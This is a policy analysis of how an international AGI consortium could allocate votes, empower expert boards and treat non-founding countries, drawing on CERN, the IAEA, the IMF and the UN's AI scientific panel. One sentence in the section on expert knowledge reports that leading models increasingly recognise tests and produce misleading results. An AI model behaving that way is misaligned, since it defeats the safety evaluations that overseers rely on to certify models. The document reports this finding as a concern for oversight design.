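Suppose each founder of an AGI consortium received 100 credits a year. A country that spread them evenly over 25 decisions could cast two votes on each. A country that cared about only one decision could cast ten votes on it and none on the rest. If New Zealand gave up its influence on other decisions, it could therefore have as much influence as the United States on a question that mattered greatly to it, such as whether to let members use the consortium's AI in weapons.

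Posner and Sykes propose quadratic voting for international organisations. The results would depend heavily on how members got their credits. If members bought votes with money, rich countries could more easily afford to express mild preferences than poor countries could afford to express strong ones.

Quadratic voting would reduce a rich member's advantage without removing it. If the nine founders received credits in proportion to their equity, the eight smaller shares were equal, and every founder spent all its credits on one decision, the United States would cast about 40 per cent of the votes. It would cast 78 per cent under ordinary equity-weighted voting.

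Members could also cheat by sharing credits. A country with 100 credits can buy ten votes, but if it secretly gives half to an ally, the two can buy seven each. The leading state would have the most credits to give away and could offer access to chips or models in return for votes.

Quadratic voting works best when members face many decisions and care about different ones. An AGI consortium might face a few decisions that matter greatly to every member, such as whether to train or release a much more capable model. If every member spent all its credits on the same vote, the result would depend on how the charter distributed them.

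## Scientists and safety experts or state delegates on the board

The voting rules described so far divide power among governments, each represented by a state delegate who votes as instructed. A charter could also give seats or powers to scientists and safety experts, who would serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions. Several existing bodies mix the two. Gavi's board has a seat for research institutes, and the Coal and Steel Community was governed by nine independent officials who needed ministers' assent for some decisions.

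A charter can give experts the power to advise, certify or block. Governments can ignore advice. Experts who certify decide whether a condition in the charter has been met, such as whether a model has passed the safety tests required for release. The charter then determines what happens next. Experts who can block can stop a decision that every government supports. Certification is close to blocking when nothing can proceed without a certificate, but experts can refuse one only on grounds listed in the charter.

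Experts could instead vote alongside governments. Suppose the nine founders in Forethought's plan and three experts had one vote each, and a decision required seven votes. Four governments could then outvote the other five if all three experts sided with them. The losing governments could reasonably object that no electorate chose the experts. A separate expert body avoids this problem.

### CERN's scientists

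Each state may send two delegates to CERN's Council, by custom one from the government and one from the country's scientific community. The scientist can influence the state's position before a vote but has no separate vote.

Independent advice comes from the Scientific Policy Committee, which the Council created at its first meeting in 1954. Four of its eight original members were Nobel laureates and a fifth became one later, according to CERN's *Welcome to the Scientific Policy Committee*. Under its current terms of reference (CERN, 2023), the committee advises on research priorities, the medium-term plan and senior appointments. It decides only how it functions and matters concerning its temporary working groups.

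Appointed members of the committee serve a single four-year term and do not represent any state. No one can belong to both the committee and a Council delegation at the same time. The heads of several physics committees also sit on the committee because of their posts, and they too serve in a personal capacity.

The Council appoints members but has little choice over whom, because a selection committee of seven proposes only one candidate for each vacancy. The Scientific Policy Committee picks three of the seven from its own present and past members. The other four formerly held senior posts, including President of the Council and Director-General. Governments may suggest candidates but have no reserved seats on the selection committee.

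Each member state may send a "scientific delegate" to observe the committee's ordinary meetings, so small countries can hear the same technical discussion as large ones. The committee can also meet without these observers, and the Director-General attends its closed sessions only at the chair's invitation. An AGI consortium's experts would need similar privacy to criticise the management or a powerful member. But CERN keeps the committee's papers confidential by default, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when the Council has overruled its scientists.

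### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has no government delegates. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

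An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

The 40 members come from 37 countries. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute but only two of the 40 seats, the same number as China and Germany. The members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, under a rule that one must come from a developed country and one from a developing country.

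The panel advises only on non-military uses of AI and cannot set or enforce rules. It produces an annual report, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and shorter briefs when it sees a need. The UN cannot review or approve its findings. Governments still control its future, because the General Assembly can reconsider its terms in 2027 and its funding depends on voluntary contributions.

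Countries disagreed about how independent the UN's AI panel should be from governments. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. A country with few AI specialists may well have more to gain from a government seat than from an independent panel. The negotiators also could not agree on detailed procedures, so the panel has to write its own.

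### The Oxford proposal

An early UN draft, from March 2025, paired 20 experts with a 40-member advisory committee whose members would serve in a personal capacity. To keep governments involved, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that the 40 committee members be states instead.

| Body | Members | Who chooses them | Main powers |
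|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council | 40 states | The General Assembly, for three years | Approves the experts; amends and approves the annual report |
| Expert Committee | 15–20 experts | The Secretary-General proposes them and the Council approves them, for two years | Drafts the annual report; oversees the working groups |
| Four working groups | 15–20 experts each | The Expert Committee | Report on risks, impacts, access and development |

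One option would reserve three or four Council seats for each region and leave the rest open. By convention, the Council would include the leading AI countries. The United States could therefore expect a lasting seat, but it would have only one of the 40 votes.

The experts' draft would be the default text. A state that disagreed could add a footnote, but changing the wording would take two-thirds of the Council, or 27 states. Fourteen states could therefore protect any sentence the experts had written. However, the Council would also have to approve the finished report, by two-thirds if it could not reach consensus, so 14 states could hold up the whole document. They could use that power to bargain for changes that would not otherwise win 27 votes.

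Morse and colleagues partly guard against this by letting each working group publish its own report as a preliminary draft before the Council votes. Their rule would also be quicker than the one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments approve the summary for policymakers by consensus. IPCC assessments take six or seven years, while the Oxford plan called for a report every year.

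The General Assembly dropped the second body and kept a single panel of 40 experts. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

### Expert boards in the plan for a CERN for AI

Petropoulos and colleagues would put politicians in charge of their CERN for AI, with two independent expert boards to advise them. The blueprint gives neither board an explicit power to stop anything.

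The Mission Alignment Board would audit the institution on strategic matters and publish parts of its findings without interference from management. It would also advise on which research programmes to start. The political board would choose the Mission Alignment Board's first members. After that, members would propose their own successors, whom the political board could reject.

The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on expanding programmes and releasing models. It would help management write the safety and security framework, then audit how well the institution followed it. The political board would appoint the Scaling and Deployment Board's members in stages, so the experts closest to decisions about releasing models would depend more on governments for their seats than those who monitor the institution's mission.

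The blueprint is unclear about how much power the Scaling and Deployment Board would have. In one passage its recommendations are advisory, but in another the political board approves major scaling and release decisions that the experts have proposed. If a release required a proposal from the experts, they could block it by not making one, but if the political board could act without a proposal, they could only object. The Scaling and Deployment Board would also share responsibility for day-to-day enforcement of the safety framework, but the blueprint does not give it authority to halt a training run that broke the rules.

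The Mission Alignment Board would draft a plan for strengthening oversight, with new checks that would take effect once AI reached certain capabilities. The political board and the Executive Director would both have to approve the plan, so either could veto stricter supervision of their own work. The blueprint also does not specify who would decide that AI had reached those capabilities. Assigning that decision to one of the expert boards would give it a real power to certify.

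### An expert committee to declare AGI

Under Forethought's draft treaty, an expert committee would decide when developers had achieved AGI if members disagreed about whether it existed. This is the only power to certify that the treaty gives experts. The committee's ruling would start the five-year period for agreeing on permanent terms. Since the treaty also sets a final date of 2045, the ruling would affect the deadline only if AGI arrived before 2040. If it arrived in 2030, the deadline would move from 2045 to 2035.

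The leading state would benefit from a late ruling because the interim terms give it a majority of the votes. The treaty's demanding definition of AGI would help that state argue for delay, since it could point to any work that people still did better than AI. The draft does not specify who appoints the committee or who may ask it to rule. Appointments are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently choose all the members by an ordinary vote.

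OpenAI and Microsoft tried something similar in October 2025, when OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration it made that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that an earlier agreement had reportedly defined AGI by profits of about $100 billion. In April 2026 the companies announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

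That panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, and the two companies could abolish it by changing their contract. An AGI consortium could avoid the first weakness by letting any founder ask for a ruling. The second weakness is harder to avoid under Forethought's draft because the United States could amend the treaty alone at launch unless the founders' condition were restored.

Forethought's draft gives experts no role in judging whether a model is safe. Members would agree on a safety policy by supermajority, but the treaty does not specify who would check that a particular model complied.

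Other plans leave the question open or put experts in management. Under MAGIC, world leaders and AI experts would decide when innovation could safely proceed, but the plan does not explain what would happen if they disagreed. Leicht would have the founding researchers run a bridge-power company, so they would be the people a safety board ought to supervise. MIRI's draft treaty gives experts the most authority, since the head of its technical body would have a temporary emergency power to tighten the limit on training runs.

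### Knowledge and independence

The best argument for expert boards is that most governments cannot judge frontier AI themselves. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the skills to assess the most capable models. In the consortium Forethought proposes, New Zealand might have to vote on releasing a model that only American companies and officials had examined closely. A shared expert board would give every member the same assessment, which would reduce the leading state's information advantage without changing voting weights.

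Experts may also agree more easily than governments. The UN panel includes people from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, and its report represents their broad consensus. But the report was not binding, and no member had to endorse every point. The same people might find it harder to agree on whether to withhold a model that could be worth billions to their own country.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel smoothed over disagreements it should have published. They also note that its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some prominent members. They want the panel to explain how it ranks topics, though they do not question those members' integrity. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

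Members' jobs and the panel's funding are another difficulty. By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The panel has named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave, and Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests in the report. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (September 2026), Ahmed reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

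Independent experts also need information from the developers they assess. The panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, but Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's own claims about AI capabilities rely heavily on developers' evidence. The panel also says that leading models are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, so even experts with full access could certify a dangerous model by mistake.

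An AGI consortium with a monopoly would make this dependence worse, because it would control access to every frontier model and employ many of the people who understood them. Governments would probably also issue the experts' security clearances, and could remove a troublesome expert by withdrawing their clearance. A charter could protect the experts by guaranteeing them access to models and a budget that members could not cut in response to an unwelcome finding.

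Morse and colleagues would bar current employees of companies and governments from the Expert Committee, along with anyone earning substantial consulting fees from them. These stricter rules on outside interests would exclude many of the people who know the newest models best. To compensate, they would allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group and provide for consultation with a separate industry council.

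Experts also lack a mandate to make political choices. They can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but not how much risk a country should accept in return for new medicines. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act by the time there is enough evidence for a decision. The burden of proof matters as much as the experts' judgement. When the evidence is inconclusive, a rule that requires proof of safety would block a release, while one that requires proof of danger to stop it would let it proceed. Governments should choose between these rules in the charter before asking scientists to apply one.

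### Whether governments follow expert advice

Expert advice has a mixed record of influencing governments. The Montreal Protocol (1987) required countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals and to review the treaty regularly with panels of experts. As the scientific evidence grew stronger, governments agreed in 1990 to phase out those chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 moved the date up to 1996 for developed countries. The treaty allowed a supermajority to tighten existing limits for every member, so one reluctant government could not block a response to new evidence. But companies were also developing substitutes, which made the advice much cheaper to follow.

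Scientists could only advise the governments that manage Atlantic tuna fishing, and several of the voting members had large fishing fleets. In 2008 the scientists recommended a catch of at most 15,000 tonnes of eastern bluefin tuna, but the governments set a quota of 22,000 tonnes for the following year. The leading state in an AGI consortium could be similarly tempted to disregard safety experts' advice if its companies would profit from an early release.

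Involving governments in the scientific work may make them more willing to use it. At the IPCC, governments help to choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. Oweke argues that a good balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy can spur collective action, and that findings can become irrelevant to policy if the scientific work is completely isolated from governments. However, getting IPCC summaries approved has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

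A panel that mixes academics and officials can also connect experts with governments. For the International AI Safety Report, countries nominated members of an advisory panel who would promote the findings at home. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* lists academics from Brazil and China alongside serving officials, such as France's national coordinator for AI and an adviser at the European AI Office. Officials can take findings straight to their ministers, but they are poorly placed to certify something their own government wants to deny.

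The UN panel is too new to show much effect. It presented its report in July 2026 at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum with no regulatory powers. Tucker and colleagues note that the US executive branch issued its order against Anthropic's models a month earlier, and reversed it 18 days later, at its own discretion and with no statutory process. A consortium could require experts to certify that a listed danger existed before any member issued such an order.

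### How an expert veto would change the votes

If an expert committee had to consent to the ordinary decisions that Forethought's plan leaves to the United States, the committee and the United States would each have half the voting power on the Banzhaf index, because each would be critical to every winning coalition. That would greatly restrain the United States, provided it did not appoint the committee. To prevent that, the charter would have to either make appointments a major decision and restore the founders' condition, or use a selection process like CERN's.

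Major decisions would require the experts' consent in addition to meeting the founders' condition. The United States would have 20 per cent of the voting power instead of 25, the committee would also have 20 per cent, and each of the other eight founders would have 7.5 per cent. An absolute veto would still be hard to justify, since a few unelected people could stop something that all nine governments wanted. The veto could also preserve the leading state's advantage if that state controlled the best existing models and the experts refused to approve new ones.

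A weaker veto could let governments overrule the experts, but only with a larger majority than usual. The Oxford proposal's two-thirds rule would not work if the consortium counted votes by equity, because the United States would have 78 per cent of them at launch. Giving each founder one vote would be better, but a two-thirds rule would then add nothing, since Forethought's proposal already requires six of the nine founders to approve a model's release. If an expert objection raised the requirement to eight, any two founders could block the release. Without an objection, it would take four to block it by the count of founders.

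## What countries outside the founding group receive

Under Forethought's plan, nine governments would decide when to release a model, and the other 184 members of the United Nations would start without a seat on the board. A consortium can offer these countries money, access to its models, protection from attack, and a vote. The money, access, and protection may be worth a great deal, but a country without a vote depends on the consortium's members to keep providing them.

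| Plan | Money | Access to models | Protection | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | A share in 10 per cent of the equity | Paid use of models the consortium releases | A promise to respect their sovereignty | Only if they buy equity |
| MAGIC | Economic gains, at a later stage | Scientific results, after vetting | A ban on rival projects | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | No project to share in | No shared models | A ban on superintelligence | None on the Council |
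| Centre for Future Generations | Not specified | Less sensitive research and cloud products, for partial members | Not specified | Full members only |
| Coal and Steel model (2026) | Not specified | Computing quotas that favour population and need | Part control of an off-switch | Yes, with weights undecided |

Any country could join MAGIC and share its benefits, but the proposal has no formula for calculating how much each would get. Forethought's plan has enough numbers to calculate each country's share.

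### The 10 per cent reserve

Forethought would divide half of this reserve equally among countries in good standing and half by population. The table uses UN population projections for 2026 and assumes that all 184 countries outside the founding group qualify and that the founders take no share.

| Country | People (millions) | From the equal half (per cent of all equity) | From the population half | Total |
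|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Brazil | 214 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Kenya | 59 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Dominica | 0.07 | 0.03 | Almost nothing | 0.03 |

About nine-tenths of the world's people would share a tenth of the equity. Half of this reserve would be divided equally among their countries and half by population. The equal division doesn't help every weak country, only those with fewer than about 41 million people, the average for the group. If the whole reserve were divided by population, Kenya would get slightly more and India almost twice as much.

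The draft treaty gives members their own benefits in addition to those of non-members in good standing, which suggests that the founders would also draw on the reserve. If they do, India's share would fall to about 0.9 per cent.

India would not gain a board seat even at 1.01 per cent, because the reserve is a gift and seats go to countries that provide more than 1 per cent of the investment. If the paying members put in $1 trillion, a seat would cost over $10 billion, which India could afford but Kenya probably could not.

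The reserve could still bring in money. If the consortium paid out $1 trillion of profit in a year, India would receive about $10 billion, or $7 a person, and Kenya about $660 million, or $11 a person. The United States would receive $520 billion, nearly $1,500 a person, as the return on a far larger investment. But the draft treaty does not list paying out profits as a major decision, so the United States could apparently use its majority to reinvest everything in the next training run, and countries outside the founding group would receive nothing that year.

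### Who decides on good standing

The proposal and its draft treaty define good standing differently. In the main text, a country qualifies by agreeing to stop training frontier models. Under the treaty, a country must have verifiably not tried to train a model with more than 10^27 operations without permission, and must not have carried out cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members. A government that had hacked American companies but stopped its frontier training could therefore qualify under the main text but not under the treaty. The treaty sets no time limit on past conduct, so it is unclear whether such a government could ever qualify.

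Non-member countries in good standing could buy access to the models the consortium chose to open up, and could trade in products developed by AI. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty or persecute people on their soil, and to give them "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". The right to buy frontier chips is listed only as a benefit of membership, so a non-member that followed every rule could still have to pay the consortium for access to AI.

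A country without good standing would lose all of this and would be "cut out of any AI-related trade". Forethought intends this threat to give countries that do not want to join a reason to respect minimal safety standards. The draft does not define AI-related trade. Once AI could do nearly all economically useful work, most manufactured goods and many services might qualify as AI-related, and losing good standing would then resemble a general embargo.

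Only members would vote on whether a country was in good standing. That vote counts as a major decision, so the United States could decide every case alone at launch under the treaty's wording, but would need five other founders to agree under the main text.

The draft also does not specify whether outside countries have standing by default. If a country has no standing until the members grant it, the United States can keep any country out, and so can any four of the other founders under the main text's rule. If every country has standing until the members remove it, the same vetoes can block a removal. The second default is much better for outsiders, but it would also let one sympathetic member with a veto shield a country that was secretly training a dangerous model.

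The promise of protection has a similar weakness. Enforcing the consortium's agreements is another major decision that the United States can veto. If the American government used AI against a country in good standing, the consortium could not act without American consent. The country would have no vote, and the draft provides no hearing or court.

According to Forethought's overview of international organisations, developing countries complain that the World Bank lends more readily to states on good terms with its creditors and attaches counterproductive conditions to its loans. A consortium that decided each year who could trade in AI would face the same suspicion of favouritism, with much more at stake.

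### Basic votes and regional seats

The mildest remedy is to give every country a few votes regardless of what it pays, like the basic votes at the IMF and the World Bank. The half of Forethought's reserve that is divided equally among countries is about the same size, 5 per cent, but it consists of money rather than votes.

If a consortium gives each member a fixed number of basic votes, those votes can shrink as a share of the total as contributions grow. This happened at the IMF, whose founders gave each member 250 basic votes. Votes based on financial contributions multiplied as the fund grew, and basic votes fell from about 11 per cent of the total to about 2 per cent. A reform agreed in 2008 tripled basic votes and fixed their share at 5.5 per cent.

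Basic votes on that scale would do little to restrain the leading state in an AGI consortium. If all 193 UN members shared 5.5 per cent of the votes equally and the rest followed the founders' equity at launch, the United States would still have about 73 per cent, more than the two-thirds it needs for a major decision under the draft treaty. The charter would have to set aside about 14 per cent of the votes as basic votes to bring the United States below two-thirds, and about 36 per cent to end its majority.

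The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) instead uses seats on its 35-member Board of Governors. Under its statute, the outgoing Board designates 13 members for their nuclear technology, starting with the ten most advanced in the world and adding the most advanced state from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects the other 22 under regional quotas. An African state can therefore join the Board as the most advanced in Africa, even if European countries without seats have larger nuclear industries.

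Each governor has one vote. If all 35 attend, the 22 elected members can pass an ordinary decision against the 13 designated ones. They cannot pass the budget or elect a Director General on their own, because Forethought lists both as needing a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes. The advanced states can together block these decisions, but none has a veto alone.

In an AGI consortium with the same board as the IAEA, the United States would be sure of a seat and would have one vote in 35. The designated seats would matter most to countries such as India, Brazil or South Africa, which could qualify by leading their regions in AI, without buying equity. Somebody would have to judge which country was most advanced, and that judgement can be political. In 1977 the IAEA's Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the stronger nuclear programme but was under apartheid.

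Countries care about getting seats early because a promise of later representation may take decades to fulfil. IAEA members, for example, approved a larger Board of 43 in 1999, but the change needs ratification by two-thirds of them, and by 2025 too few had ratified.

### The campaign against weighted voting

By the 1960s, former colonies made up a large part of the UN's membership but had few votes in the institutions that controlled money. Developing countries began to oppose weighted voting and push for formal voting by blocs. In 1964 they gained the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), an alternative to the rich countries' trade agreement, GATT. Forethought, drawing on Zamora, describes UNCTAD as the first organisation with formal blocs based on politics instead of function.

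At UNCTAD, developing countries had enough votes to pass resolutions, but rich countries did not have to carry them out. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, which began work in 1977, came closer to sharing control over money. It divided its votes equally among rich industrial countries, oil exporters and other developing countries. This suited a fund in which oil exporters supplied much of the capital. In the 1990s, the members replaced it with a system that tied votes partly to contributions.

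Some developing countries supported weighted voting in development banks and commodity agreements, where it helped to keep lenders and large buyers involved. Developing countries objected more strongly to it in bodies that made rules for everybody. An AGI consortium would be both kinds of body, since it would raise capital from investors and limit what outsiders could build.

The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), which the World Bank Group added in 1988, combines the two principles. It insures companies that invest in developing countries against political and other non-commercial risks. Countries that contribute more capital get more votes, but extra "parity votes" give developed and developing countries equal totals as groups. Amendments and some other decisions need both two-thirds of the votes and 55 per cent of the shares. Because each group holds half the votes, either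 can block these decisions, and passing one requires at least a third of each group's votes.

If Forethought's plan adopted the same rule, the founders would hold half the votes, in proportion to their equity, and all other countries would hold the other half. The United States would then have 38.8 per cent of the total. It could no longer pass ordinary decisions alone, but it could still block anything that needed a two-thirds majority. A separate requirement that holders of 55 per cent of the shares approve would restore its veto at launch, when it would hold 78 per cent of the equity.

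If the outside half followed the same formula as the reserve, India would have about 5 per cent of all votes and Kenya about a third of 1 per cent. Neither could do much alone, but the outside countries could vote together to stop the founders from taking away a country's good standing. The Global Environment Facility offers a related protection, since its decisions need a majority by number of countries and a majority by financial contributions.

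### What governments have asked for

No AGI consortium has existed for governments to apply to, so their recent requests concern funds, computing power and the talks at the UN. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali called for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund with public, private and philanthropic money. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro that July, the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, Ethiopia and Indonesia, wanted the UN to have a central role in AI governance and wanted rules that met the needs of poorer countries.

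Some requests are about who makes decisions, such as developing countries' attempt to give governments a role in guiding the UN's scientific panel. Forethought's plan would provide some of the money requested but very little of the influence.

China has offered these countries an organisation they can join from the start. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (Caixin Global, 2026) notes that WAICO is outside the UN system,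 although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

Most of the first signatories were African or Asian, and the others included Russia, Brazil and Serbia (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed two weeks later, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Dominica. A Chinese spokesman said there were 38 founding members by 9 November and invited more countries to join (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). China had therefore let countries that missed the first signing become founders, which Forethought's plan would not do.

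Countries must still approve the agreement after signing it. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified it on 6 November and that a spokesman described China as the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

How WAICO's members will vote is less clear, because the foreign ministry's account of the agreement covers its aims and headquarters but not its voting rules. A year before the signing, CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, published an opinion piece that described WAICO as having "corporate voting rights" and a tiered, phased path to membership. Neither feature appears in the ministry's account, so the piece is weak evidence of what governments signed.

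If each of the 38 founders had one vote, China would have 2.6 per cent of the votes, and 26 members could pass a decision that required a two-thirds majority. If votes followed money or computing power, China would probably dominate WAICO much as the United States would dominate Forethought's consortium. The host and main sponsor could have great influence under either rule.

WAICO's published aims do not include building a frontier model, so it is not an AGI consortium. China has promised practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Ethiopia's technology ministry presented membership as a way to strengthen its digital partnerships, according to Addamah (2026), in *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*. This does not show that Ethiopia values cooperation more than votes, but a government choosing between a founder's seat at WAICO in Shanghai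 and a non-voting 0.1 per cent share of an American-led project might prefer the seat, at least until the project had a model that nobody else could match.

### A small founding group or early seats

Forethought defends a small founding group mainly because fewer governments can agree sooner, as with Intelsat, when the United States kept developing countries out of the 1964 talks. If AGI is only a few years away, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate may come too late to govern it. Secrecy is another reason, because each extra government with access to the model weights adds officials, contractors and buildings that spies could target. The Five Eyes countries already trust each other enough to share intelligence, whereas a group of 38 or 193 countries would have to build that trust first.

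Secrecy is a convincing reason to restrict access to weights and code, but a much weaker reason to restrict votes. A representative from Kenya would not need to see a model's weights to vote on whether Indonesia had kept its promises or how to divide the reserve. Charters already separate access from votes. CERN does so in the opposite way, letting associate members attend many meetings without a formal vote.

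Supporters of early seats appeal to legitimacy, since outsiders would be giving up the right to build the most powerful technology in the world, under rules that nine governments had written. But including more countries might not make the body look more legitimate to the people who work in it. In the survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, respondents who worked in international organisations thought regional organisations more legitimate than global ones. People in excluded countries might well answer differently.

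A seat may also encourage compliance, since states have more reason to evade rules that others imposed on them. Forethought lists lower compliance among the weaknesses of weighted voting, based on theory rather than measurements. The effect would depend on the country. Kenya could not train a frontier model in 2026, so it would give up little by promising not to try, and the promise would do little to protect others. China's promise would matter far more. As better algorithms reduced the computing power needed, more countries would be able to train such a model, and their willingness to comply would become more important.

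The compliance argument supports seats for countries that could soon build a rival system or help someone else build one, while the legitimacy argument supports seats for populous countries and poor ones. The IAEA's mixed board serves both purposes, so it is a better model than basic votes.

Countries will sometimes join an institution that gives them only a small share of the votes. Britain and the Netherlands both joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where Britain has about 3 per cent of the votes and the Netherlands about 1 per cent. Forethought infers that Western allies might accept weighted voting in other institutions, but warns that lending institutions could be a special case. Poorer countries have been the main opponents of weighted voting, which suggests they might not accept it.

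A charter could keep the founding group small and still give outsiders seats on the first day, by limiting what their representatives vote on. Countries in each of the IAEA's eight regions could elect one representative. Revoking a country's good standing would need both the usual supermajority of members and the agreement of five of the eight representatives. The representatives could also vote on payments from the reserve and on complaints that a member had broken its promise of protection. The founders would keep control of training, security and release.

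This would leave the United States with nearly all its power over development, but would stop it from cutting a country off from AI trade merely because the two had quarrelled. However, regional allies might protect a government that really was training a dangerous model. An emergency clause could reduce that risk by letting the founders suspend a country's access for thirty days. Access would then return unless the representatives agreed to extend the suspension.

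## Would the leading state join on stricter terms?

Regional seats, a founders' condition or a cap on votes would all take power from the United States, which could respond by staying out. Forethought defends its 52 per cent design by assuming that an AGI consortium needs the United States to succeed and that the United States would not accept less influence. The second assumption is a prediction about American politics, based mainly on the United States' current dominance in AI, which would probably continue without a consortium.

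If the American share of the votes fell from 52 to 34 per cent, the United States could still veto any decision that needed two-thirds. It would lose only the power to pass ordinary decisions without an ally. The prediction that it would refuse to join therefore holds only if Washington would rather give up the consortium than bargain with partners over routine matters.

### What allies can offer and threaten

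Allies can offer to share the costs. If members paid $1 trillion for the 90 points of equity on sale under Forethought's proposal, the eight other founders would contribute $167 billion and later members $256 billion. That would spare the United States 42 per cent of the bill, but the later money might come slowly or not at all. Brookings expected five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, so the founders' contribution would help but would hardly decide whether the United States joined.

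Talent is a better inducement. Forethought expects that allied involvement would reassure foreign researchers who are wary of American dominance. It expects the same for some of the best American researchers, who would otherwise be reluctant to join a government project or accept its security rules, especially under a president they disliked. Allied governments could threaten to ban their citizens from American projects, but they would struggle to enforce this on people who already live in California.

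The allies' strongest bargaining position is in chips. They could promise the United States first access during a shortage, or agree to sell the most advanced chips only to the consortium. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, or to supply China instead.

The United States has already secured some of this cooperation without giving anyone a vote. Its supply-chain initiative, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A firm commitment would still have some value, because a non-binding declaration cannot guarantee chips in a shortage.

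A country that withheld machines would also risk retaliation. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, most of which American companies design. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance about access to American frontier models after the US government held back Anthropic's Fable 5. That worry gives allies a reason to want a vote, but they also have much to lose in a dispute.

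The other threats are weaker. Germany and the Netherlands could not close their own markets to American AI, because the EU sets trade policy for its members. A rival project would take years and hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies could more easily buy large numbers of chips and promise to use them only in a joint project, but they would depend on American companies for the chips. Forethought also mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war, none of which is plausible from the eight countries it wants as founders.

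Forethought accepts that many of these threats look unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all their power. It adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires little of the United States. It cites Intelsat, where the Europeans won concessions even though they couldn't build a rival system.

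That reply works only for mild terms. The more control allies ask Washington to give up, the more credible their threats have to be. Forethought's 52 per cent may therefore reflect the allies' weak position as much as any fixed American limit, and allies that negotiated together might get better terms. Washington could discourage joint negotiation with a warning like the State Department's draft letter on "duplicative initiatives".

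Whether the United States would join on stricter terms also depends on how important its leaders expect AI to be. Forethought describes one scenario in which they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and another in which they expect an intelligence explosion, with algorithms improving perhaps 100,000-fold within a year. It considers the first more likely but thinks a consortium would be easier to create in the second, because Washington would accept much larger sacrifices and allies would make more extreme threats. However, leaders who expected an intelligence explosion would also have more to gain from keeping AGI to themselves.

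### What the United States has accepted before

| Body | American share | What the United States could block alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | 61 per cent of votes | Major decisions |
| Intelsat's Board, from 1973 | At most 40 per cent of votes | Nothing, if all but three governors agreed |
| International Monetary Fund | About 17 per cent of votes | Changes to the charter |
| ITER, during construction | 9.1 per cent of costs, and 1 of 9 votes under the draft voting rules | Matters that require unanimity |
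| International Seabed Authority (never joined) | 1 of 36 Council seats | The budget, through a committee |

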